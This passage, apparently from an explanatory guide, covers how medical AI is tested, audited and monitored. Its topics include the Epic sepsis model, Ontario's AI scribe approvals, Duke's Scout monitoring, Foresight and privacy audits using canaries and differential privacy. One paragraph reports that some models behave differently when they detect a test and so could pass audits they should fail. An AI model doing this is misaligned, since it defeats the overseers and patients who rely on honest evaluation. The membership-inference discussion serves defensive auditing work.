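Here *p* is the average of the two event rates and *d* is the difference between them. A trial with the number of patients given by the formula has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, *p* is 0.015 and *d* is 0.01, so each group needs about 2,400 patients. About 0.37% of the control group died or went into hospital. To detect a fall of a quarter in that rate, each group would need about 60,000. Both figures would rise because patients who share a clinician are not fully independent. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

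A hospital might hope for reassurance from a test with no failures at all. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

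| Cases with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower or zero. But a hospital that saw no failures in 1,000 cases could not rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses. If only 50 of those cases involved uninsured patients, it could not rule out a failure rate of about 6% among them. A single failure in the 1,000 cases would raise the overall bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

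The calculation also applies to checks on the tests themselves. The physicians who read 508 replies from Microsoft's simulated patient found none that gave away the diagnosis, which is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6%. Physicians made about 14 requests per case. If each reply carried that risk independently, as many as 8% of cases could include a reply that gave away the diagnosis.

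Real tests often give less assurance than the formula suggests. If a hospital takes 100 patients' notes and rewords each ten times, it has 1,000 runs but much less evidence about new patients than 1,000 separate patients would provide. The formula also assumes that the software and patients stay the same and that someone notices every failure. A hospital that counts a patient's discharge as safe because she did not return may have missed her admission to another hospital.

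No hospital will collect 300,000 cases without a failure before it starts using a model. It can learn more by concentrating on cases where failure is likely or especially harmful, such as those of older patients who take steroids, and by continuing to count failures after release. The same bound limits what a privacy test can show when nobody manages to extract a patient's data.

### How many medical AI devices have had such trials?

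For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for evidence about every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
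| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of these devices are not generative, and many do a narrow job such as marking a suspicious area on a scan. Some may not need their own outcome trial. If software only measures the width of a blood vessel, a comparison with careful human measurements may be enough. The search could also have missed unregistered studies or studies that did not name the device. Even so, three is very few for a field in which people often defend opaque models by comparing them with drugs.

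The count also leaves out generative tools that regulators do not treat as medical devices. One example is AI Consult, which Kenya's medical device regulator decided was outside its remit. AI Consult is one of the few generative tools with a randomised trial of patient outcomes.

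## Who audits, and what can an auditor see?

Most hospitals will have to decide about generative tools without an outcome trial, so they depend on someone having examined the tools properly. The discharge model's 2% missed-admission rate on the hospital's past patients is a start, but the staff who measured it may also have recommended buying the model.

An audit should also specify the version of the model, its standing instructions and the patients it is meant for. It should define failure in advance, for example as a missed-admission rate above 5% in any group of at least 100 patients. The auditor should have nothing to lose by failing the model, enough access to check the criteria, and the power to publish the verdict. Someone must also have a duty to act on the verdict. The discharge model would fail the 5% criterion, because 8 of the 100 uninsured patients came back. The hospital would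 have to fix the problem or stop using the model for uninsured patients.

Audits in practice often have problems with scope, independence, access, professionalism and disclosure. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) list these problems in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, taking them from earlier work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. They warn that a poor audit can do harm by giving people false grounds for trusting a system.

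### Auditing the discharge model step by step

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that developers or hospitals can follow. Its worked example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays, but the steps also suit the discharge model.

The auditor begins by writing down the AI system's intended use and impact. The use might be to advise clinicians about adults with abdominal pain once all test results are back. The impact might be fewer unnecessary nights in hospital with no rise in missed admissions. The auditor also names any outcome so serious that it should never happen, such as sending home a patient whose scan shows a burst appendix.

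The auditor next maps how information reaches the model, what staff do with the output, and what could go wrong. Liu and colleagues borrow an engineering method, failure modes and effects analysis, in which the auditor scores and ranks the possible failures. The hip-fracture audit scored severity from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic) and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). In this invented example, the auditor multiplies the two scores.

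| Possible failure of the discharge model | Severity | Frequency | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends discharge more readily for uninsured patients | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Gives advice before the white-cell count arrives | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Overlooks steroids that hide an infection | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Suggests a follow-up date when the clinic is closed | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers only help the auditor decide what to examine first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of safety.

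The auditor then collects documents, including a description of the training data, a summary of the model and the results of earlier tests. For a language model, the auditor should also collect the hospital's standing instructions to the model. Liu and colleagues consider access to the complete training data a low priority, because a model's errors on its training data often have little to do with its errors in use.

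Testing starts with reading the errors one by one to see what they have in common. In the hip-fracture audit, many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditor had every such case labelled and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. An auditor of the discharge model would read the notes of the 40 patients who came back. If several had been taking steroids, the auditor would find every steroid user among the 2,000 patients the model would have discharged and count how many came back.

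The auditor can choose other groups in advance, from routine data such as age and sex or by using clinical knowledge to pick out groups such as patients with missing results. Rates from small groups are unreliable, so a bad result in one is a reason to collect more cases. The auditor also tries to make the model fail, for instance by deleting the line about insurance or adding an old, mistaken diagnosis.

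Each problem then needs a fix and somebody to carry it out. The developer could retrain the model or narrow its stated use. The hospital could add a second check, stop using the model for some patients or withdraw it. If the hospital excludes steroid users, a senior doctor might assess them instead. Liu and colleagues caution that such exclusions can create a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care. They also suggest a "hard stop", where the hospital removes the model at once if its performance falls below a minimum agreed beforehand. The audit ends with a report and a plan for the next audit.

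The procedure needs some adaptation for generative models. A hip is either fractured or not, but a discharge recommendation can be right even when its justification omits something important. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as an error in the text and read enough of it to find errors.

### What each kind of access can reveal

An auditor with black-box access can only send the model text and read its replies. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activations. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a system, including its training data.

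| Access | What it could reveal about the discharge model | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Error rates by patient group; whether deleting the insurance line changes the advice | Failures that nobody thinks to test for |
| Logs and documentation | Which version ran on a given night; what staff did with its advice; whether the developer tested uninsured patients | Faults that nobody recorded |
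| Weights | Inputs that make it fail, found by guided search; internal features linked to insurance; abilities that later training only hid | How staff use the advice; mechanisms that current methods cannot interpret |
| Training data | Leaked test cases; biased or harmful content | How the finished model behaves with new patients |

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can find failures this way but cannot show that there are none, because there are too many possible inputs to try. The results depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also reveal little about how to repair a fault.

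An auditor who has the weights can use software to calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and to search in the direction most likely to cause a failure. Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If nobody can tell from its activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of acceptable replies would be. The same test would probably not show that the discharge model ignores insurance status. The notes record whether a patient has insurance, so the model's activations very likely carry that information, and the auditor would still have to find out whether it affects the advice.

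Liu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that an auditor can get most of the benefit of white-box access by testing the model on new cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the minimum for an informative audit. It also points out that queries provide evidence about the actual system without requiring the auditor to understand how it works inside.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to know. To measure how often the discharge model is wrong about this hospital's patients, an auditor needs to be able to query the model and see good records of what happened to those patients. The weights are much more useful when the auditor is looking for a rare failure or a hidden behaviour. Most hospitals would probably gain more from better logs and documentation than from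 weights they lack the staff to analyse.

### Why developers withhold more

Developers worry that an auditor might leak trade secrets or a model that others could misuse. Casper and colleagues add that developers also have a self-interested motive to limit auditors' access, because a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. They also report that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

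Three kinds of safeguard have been proposed for giving auditors access to a model. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model's weights. They could work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Or they could sign confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors, who routinely see sensitive information.

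Developers had made limited use of these ideas when Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024. OpenAI let customers train GPT-3.5 further through an interface, but the known outside audits of leading models relied on queries and limited documentation. A hospital that runs a model with published weights can inspect the model itself, though it may still know little about the training data.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

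Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's medical centre published an external study of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

Researchers estimated a 63% chance that Epic's sepsis prediction model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it. Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood research institute, reports that 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays in the study involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. If it also raised alerts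 for 18% of hospital stays, only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Part of the gap arose because the researchers defined sepsis using diagnostic criteria from public bodies, whereas Epic relied on billing codes. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. Hospitals could have debated the definition before installing the model if an auditor had set out the criteria.

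The first version was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of measurements, so its problems did not come from the kind of opacity found in large models. But it was proprietary, and many hospitals used it before outsiders had published a test of it. It also treated antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that this may have contributed to its poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to be much help.

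Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published the first external study of it across multiple health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits in four systems. The new version did better than the old one on every measure at every site. Its ranking score was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

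In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version, so publishing a bad result was not enough to make them replace it. Epic is at least having customers validate Curiosity, its generative health-record model, before release, but this is not an independent audit with published results.

### Recent audits and hospital monitoring

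The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviews how the province approved 20 AI scribes, generative tools that turn doctors' recorded consultations into medical notes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had given every supplier the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 approved scribes recorded the wrong drug, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one test.

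Supply Ontario approved the suppliers partly because accuracy was worth only 20 of 530 points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. The pass mark was 371, with no minimum for any single criterion, so a supplier could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still passed with 437. Suppliers also produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run the recordings several times or edited the results. They only had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes.

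The audit is strong evidence about the approval process, but two recordings are too few to estimate how often the scribes make mistakes. To produce it, the Auditor General needed only score sheets, suppliers' documents and the power to publish, not any model's weights. Supply Ontario accepted four of the five recommendations addressed to it and part of the fifth.

According to JMIR, physicians objected that the audit ignored their duty to check the notes. But the scribes did not have to include a feature for doctors to confirm they had checked, and checking does not catch everything. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians used a language model for advice. They found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 such recommendations had ended up in the final notes. The tool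 also fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first draft in 118 visits, so a hospital that switched it off would lose that protection.

Duke University's health system monitors a generative tool called Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and cites the relevant entries. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, describe 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. Staff can save a prompt for reuse, and the evidence Duke requires increases with the number of users:

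| Who may use the saved prompt | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| One person | That person checks every output |
| About 1–5 people | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patient cases |
| About 6–20 people | At least 30 runs, also assessed for safety, with central review |
| All eligible staff | Continuing automated checks, with major findings reported to a governance body |

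The early thresholds are low, since even five successes in five cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Only two of the 752 saved prompts had completed approval for the whole health system by August 2026.

The monitoring found faults. Clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. The Duke team told the model to copy medication details word for word, and later extended this instruction to all users. No affected summary had reached a patient's chart.

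The team that built Scout also ran this monitoring and wrote the paper, so the paper is good evidence that monitoring can find faults but weaker evidence about how many remain. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024 only 58.1% of American hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it, and that most of those had no continuous check for declining performance. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) points out that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough. For example, a patient who was wrongly sent home may never learn that a model had advised it.

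### Why a verdict goes out of date

A supplier can replace the underlying model without changing anything the clinician sees. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven versions of Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recorded consultations into chart entries, on the same 823 cases. The median score stayed between 83% and 84% for the first four versions, despite changes to the prompts and the software, then rose to about 95% when the team switched to newer language models. Although the scores improved, a hospital that did not know about the switch would have been relying on results for a different system.

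The remedy is to record the version and repeat the tests before each release. Several of the Hyperscribe researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes the tool, so their tests were not an independent audit, but they give an idea of the time and money involved. Clinicians spent 919 hours on the marking criteria, after which each new version cost about $3,600 to test. If a language model does the marking, the hospital also has to recheck that model when its version changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs, version tracking and periodic revalidation for models used this way.

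Changing a prompt can matter as much as changing the model. Duke's instruction about doses fixed a fault for every user, and a careless edit could introduce one for every user. Duke gives each saved prompt an identifier and logs every use, so staff can retest it after an update and trace who might have seen a faulty answer. But 54% of Scout tasks used prompts that were neither saved nor reused, and nobody can test all of those beforehand. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring general abilities, such as summarising, across many tasks, which might catch faults that tests of single prompts would miss.

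An audit finding that is correct at one hospital can be wrong at another because of local differences. The second Epic model needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. The four health systems in their study did this, but Liu and colleagues report concerns in Britain and Australia that few clinicians have the training to run such audits.

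An audit's verdict can also be wrong from the start, because some models behave differently when they detect a test or when the same task is presented differently. Researchers have found this in general-purpose models, and a discharge model that did better on obvious test cases than on real patients could pass an audit it should fail. Invented cases may be easy to recognise. Clinicians in the Hyperscribe study correctly identified 86% of the synthetic consultations, partly because the speakers never talked over one another. Auditors can reduce the problem by using real notes in the live system, through silent running or by sampling logged outputs. An auditor with the weights can also examine the model's internals for signs that it has detected a test, as Anthropic did.

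Who pays for an audit can also affect its verdict. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for one that asks fewer questions, and auditors who want the work have a reason to be lenient. Casper and colleagues note that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, audited OpenAI and Anthropic models voluntarily while keeping close ties with both companies, the details of which were not public. They point to American financial auditing, where the law restricts conflicts of interest and auditors follow common standards, but in 2024 they found no widely adopted norms for AI audits. A hospital could pay for the audit itself, but it may not welcome bad news about a model it has already bought. Ontario's approach avoids both problems because its Auditor General worked for neither the suppliers nor the agency that approved them.

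## What can be known about a model trained on patient records?

The Auditor General of Ontario found serious faults in the approval of AI scribes without opening any patient records. A model trained on patient records is harder to audit because someone needs to check whether it reveals facts about those patients, which requires access to their confidential records.

### Foresight

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the national version of Foresight on records of about 57 million people, nearly everyone in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including admissions, diagnoses, procedures and vaccinations.

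Like Comet, Foresight forecasts by continuing a patient's history one event at a time. Simon Ellershaw, one of the researchers, said in a presentation on *Foresight* that the team planned to test the model's forecasts of about 1,500 diseases, both for the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection and for all of 2023. The model has 243 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and took four days to train on eight graphics processors. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) says the researchers hoped to identify high-risk groups early enough to intervene.

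The team worked in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computing system in which approved researchers can analyse records but cannot take them away. The trained model has to stay there too, and results can leave only after NHS staff have checked them. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing but had no access to the data or the model.

NHS England had de-identified the records by removing names and other details that point directly to a person. The British Heart Foundation called the data "anonymous", which is too strong. Someone who knows that the woman with abdominal pain broke her wrist in a certain month, had a baby the next year and went to hospital on a particular night may find that only one history in England fits. Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model* that protecting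 privacy in powerful generative models for healthcare was an unsolved scientific problem, and that such models should stay under strict NHS control.

### The dispute over GP data

Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, explains that each GP practice in the UK is the legal controller of its patients' records. The practice's partners decide what to share and are accountable for the decision. During the pandemic, GP records in England became available for COVID-19 research, and some were used to train Foresight.

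On 29 May 2025, a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England about the model. The committee said nobody had told it that researchers were training an AI on GP records gathered for studies of COVID-19. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). NHS England also said that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement.

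medConfidential (2025), a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of health records, complained to the ICO about Foresight that July. By its own later account, the ICO decided that NHS England was the data controller and that Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the institute whose data centre had arranged access, was not. The full reasoning is hard to check, since ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator partly withheld its correspondence with NHS England about the model.

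Foresight is still paused, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that nobody has submitted the project for approval. Meanwhile, medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* says that a new government direction in 2026 allowed the reuse of GP records collected for COVID-19.

The group's most serious charge is that the project claimed success while its own preprint, published in August 2026, "confirms it has no evidence of success". The passage medConfidential quotes from the preprint supports a narrower claim. The researchers write that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, generated predictions of COVID-19 outcomes and run initial evaluations. They had not yet asked to export the results. So they did measure the model's performance, but nobody outside the team can check the figures.

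NHS England said that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" when no checked result had left the secure environment. The lack of checked results supports a complaint about the publicity, but it doesn't show that the model failed.

Some of medConfidential's other charges are weaker. It says that the original publicity barely mentioned the restriction to COVID-19 research. The King's College London announcement of 7 May 2025 states the restriction, though well down the page, and the expert comments from the Science Media Centre leave it out. medConfidential also argues that HDR UK must have controlled the data because the preprint gives an HDR UK email address for access requests, but the address does not show who decides whether to grant them.

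### Why nobody can trace a forecast to a record

If Foresight gave a patient a high risk of a heart attack, nobody could tell the patient's doctor with certainty which records had led to that forecast, because of training opacity. The direct test would be to retrain the model without one person's record and see whether the forecast changed. Each training run takes four days, so testing all 57 million people one at a time would take more than 600,000 years on the same equipment. A small change would also prove little, because two training runs on identical data can differ by chance. Statistical methods can estimate one record's influence without retraining, but only retraining can confirm the estimate.

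If a patient changes her mind about sharing her record, NHS England can delete it from a database, but it cannot find and delete the record's contribution to the weights of a model already trained on it.

A developer could offer the doctor a different kind of explanation by showing the most similar patients in the training data. Clinicians might welcome this, since those interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted to compare their own patients with the people a model had learned from. But a neighbour could identify a patient from an example such as "a woman of 34 with Huntington's disease, treated for alcohol dependence in 2021".

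Feature scores can reveal whose records were in a model's training data, even though the scores contain no names. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed this in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) for scores that measure how much a tiny change in each part of the input would change the output. A model often makes more confident predictions on examples from its training data, so its scores for them can follow a recognisable pattern. An attacker who sees the scores can use that pattern to guess whether a person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference.

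The harm from revealing that a person's record was used to train a model depends on who else is in the data. If a model was trained only on patients at an HIV clinic, anyone who can show that a man's record was included learns that he probably has HIV. Being in Foresight's training data would reveal almost nothing about a person, because nearly everyone in England is in it. The greater danger with Foresight is that somebody who already knows part of a person's history could use the model to get the rest.

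### Recall or ordinary prediction?

One test for memorisation is to give the model part of a patient's record and see whether it produces the rest, but a correct answer doesn't prove memorisation, because a good model will often be right about patients it has never seen. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. A model can reasonably infer tuberculosis from those symptoms. If the same person's prompt mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model still suggests tuberculosis because that patient had it in the training data, it has revealed private medical information.

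Researchers designed six tests that need only a model's prompts and outputs. They tried them on EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a set of American hospital records available for research. In one test, they removed from a patient's record every code directly related to a sensitive condition, had the model continue the record many times, and flagged the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the condition.

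| Sensitive condition | Patients flagged from age alone | Patients flagged from 50 codes | Share of those flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0 | 202 | 72% |

An attacker who knew only a person's age would have learned nothing, while one who knew 50 codes would have learned something about a few patients. The table cannot show whether the model had memorized those patients' records or inferred their conditions. In one flagged case, the prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also have suspected from that count.

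Tonekaboni and colleagues were more worried by the case of a 48-year-old who had a history of falls and left the emergency department soon after arriving. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, though they saw no clue to it in the prompt. Heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, however, so this could also be ordinary prediction.

The researchers changed identifying details in the prompt to distinguish memorisation from general patterns. If a prediction of hepatitis C disappears when the patient's age changes from 52 to 53, the model was probably relying on one person's record. In the two cases they show in detail, predictions stayed much the same at nearby ages, which suggests the model was using general patterns. The test can miss memorisation, because changing the age may make no difference if the other 49 codes are enough to identify a patient.

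A separate program trained on the model's internal summaries of patients did no better than chance at recovering sensitive diagnoses, and a membership test could not reliably distinguish training patients from others. Tonekaboni and colleagues did flag two very rare diagnoses that led the model to sensitive conditions, but one of them, dependence on sedatives, is nearly the same as the condition it was supposed to reveal.

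### Comparing patients the model has and hasn't seen

A more direct control is to run the same attack on patients whose records were not in the training data. Ordinary prediction should work equally well for both groups, so a higher success rate on training patients is a sign of memorisation. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) built three tests around this comparison. They trained a model with about 50 million parameters on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, and examined it early in training, when it performed best, and at the end of training.

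The first test was reconstruction. The researchers gave the model up to 400 tokens from each record of 3,000 training patients and 3,000 others, then had it predict the next 100. Its predictions improved with more context for both groups. With the longest prompts, the later versions' token accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients than for the others.

The second test concerned depression. The researchers chose 300 training patients and 300 others who had the diagnosis. They gave the model just enough of the start of each record to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data, and never included the diagnosis. The model then wrote 20 continuations for each patient. The table gives the results for the model at its best.

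| | Training patients | Patients never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with depression | 16.4% of continuations | 16.8% |
| Matched patients without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The rows differ by about five points, so even these short prompts contained some clue to who had depression. But the right-hand column shows that the clue worked just as well for patients the model had never seen. Without that column, a reader might have mistaken the difference between 16.4% and 11.0% for a leak of private information.

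### Canaries

For the third test, Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model on the same records with these labels. Medical knowledge cannot predict the label, so a model that has learned only medicine can do no better than guess. If it does better than chance for training patients, it must have retained something about those particular people. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2019 and called the planted sequences canaries.

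Let π be the probability the model gives to a patient's true label when A and B are the only choices. The memorisation score is:

μ = 2π − 1

If the woman's label is A and the model gives A a probability of 55%, her score is 0.10. A score of 0 means no preference, 1 means certainty about the right label, and −1 means certainty about the wrong one.

The researchers also measured how well the model separated patients labelled A from those labelled B. In the next table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

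| Version | Training patients | Patients never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Best | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Final | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Deliberately overfitted, 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The rise from 0.512 to 0.549 is too large to be chance with so many patients, so the model did memorise something, but only slightly. At the best stage, 30,529 training patients had a score above 0.1 and 22,311 had a score below −0.1. The difference, 8,218 patients, is 3.6% of the total. Only two patients had scores beyond 0.5 in either direction, where the model gives one label a probability of more than 75%. The model favoured the right label for one and the wrong label for the other, so nobody could have learned a particular patient's label from it with any confidence.

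The last row is a control, for which the researchers trained another model on only 1,000 patients until it had almost memorised their records. The test recovered nearly every label. This shows that the canary test can detect strong memorisation, so a weak result for the full model can't be explained by an inability to do so.

### What a null result leaves open

Stibbe and colleagues caution that finding no excess disclosure of depression does not rule out memorisation. At the model's best stage, the 95% confidence interval still included an excess of 1.6 percentage points among training patients.

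An average can also hide one badly exposed person. If the model had memorised one of the 300 patients and revealed her depression in all 20 continuations instead of the usual three, the average would have risen by less than 0.3 points. Even if a test showed that the model had memorised none of the 300, by the rule for tests with no failures the model could still have memorised up to 1% of all training patients, or nearly 2,300 people in this dataset.

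The attack may have been too weak. The researchers kept the prompts short to limit the medical clues in them, but a former partner or an employer might know much more. The model wrote at most 1,000 tokens, while about a third of patients with depression first received the diagnosis after the thousandth token of their record. The researchers report results from the overfitted control for reconstruction and canaries but not for depression, so it is unclear whether this attack would have worked even on a model that had memorized the records.

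The canary result has a different limitation, since it comes from a model trained with the labels and not from the original, although the two performed almost equally well on clinical forecasts. A chronic illness could also be easier for a model to retain than a random label, because it may appear dozens of times in a patient's record and the label appears only once.

Neither study establishes how much Foresight memorised. It has about five times as many parameters as the model with the canaries, but it was trained on far more data per parameter, which should leave less room for memorising individual records. This is some reason for optimism about the typical patient, but not about someone with a very unusual history. The evaluation plan in Ellershaw's *Foresight* presentation covers accuracy, calibration and differences between groups of patients, but lists no test for memorisation.

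### Models trained on clinical notes

The model in Stibbe and colleagues' study had a vocabulary of only 4,509 tokens, so two patients could easily share a sequence such as a blood test followed by a normal result. Two doctors are much less likely to write the same thirty-word paragraph about a patient's marriage, so if a language model trained on doctors' notes reproduces such a paragraph, it has almost certainly memorised it.

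In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026), Anran Li and colleagues examined models given further training on medical literature, exam questions and real clinical data, including more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. They found memorisation in all three settings, at higher rates than earlier researchers had reported for general-purpose models.

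Researchers have divided what models memorise into beneficial, uninformative and harmful content. Recalling a treatment guideline accurately is beneficial, repeating a standard disclaimer is uninformative, and reproducing sensitive details from a patient's notes is harmful. A hospital that trains a model on its own notes should test it for memorisation even if the original developer has already done so, because the new training can add sensitive details that the first test could not have covered.

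### Differential privacy

All these audits measure only the minimum a model leaks, because a better attack might recover more. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the training method that instead limits how much information any attack could obtain from one person's record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of patient records that differ only in one patient's record, and let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*:

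P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose training without the woman's record has a 1% chance of producing a model that leads an insurer to conclude she has depression. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, including her record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. If ε is 8, the limit is 2,981 times the original 1%, which is more than 100%, so the guarantee gives her no protection against that conclusion.

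The other number, δ, allows a small probability that the limit fails. δ has to be tiny when the dataset is large. With δ at 0.00001 and 57 million patients, a method could publish each person's record with a probability of one in 100,000 and still satisfy the definition. It would expose about 570 people.

The guarantee covers recall but not prediction. A differentially private model can still learn that people who take certain drugs often have depression, and an insurer could apply that pattern to the woman. The model could have learned the pattern without her record, so this inference does not count as a leak from her record under the guarantee.

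Researchers can also check an audit and a proof against each other. For a random label with two values, the guarantee (with δ at zero) means an attacker can guess correctly at most exp(ε) ÷ (1 + exp(ε)) of the time, which is about 73% when ε is 1. If an attacker had guessed the labels in Stibbe and colleagues' best model only for patients with scores above 0.1 or below −0.1, the guesses would have been right for 30,529 out of 52,840, or 57.8%. Treating the labels as independent, that implies an ε of at least about 0.3. The same calculation gives about 5.5 for the overfitted model.

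Neither figure is a maximum, because the researchers did not train the models with differential privacy. But if a developer had claimed a guarantee of 0.2 for the first model, the audit would have been good evidence of an error in the proof or the software.

### What the guarantee costs

The usual way to get this protection is to limit how far any one example can shift the model's weights at each training step, then add random noise to the combined change. This hides what is unusual about one person, but also some of what the model needs to learn.

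Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in 2025, shows how much performance a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy. Its developers trained it with ε of at most 2 and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. It answered about 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size.

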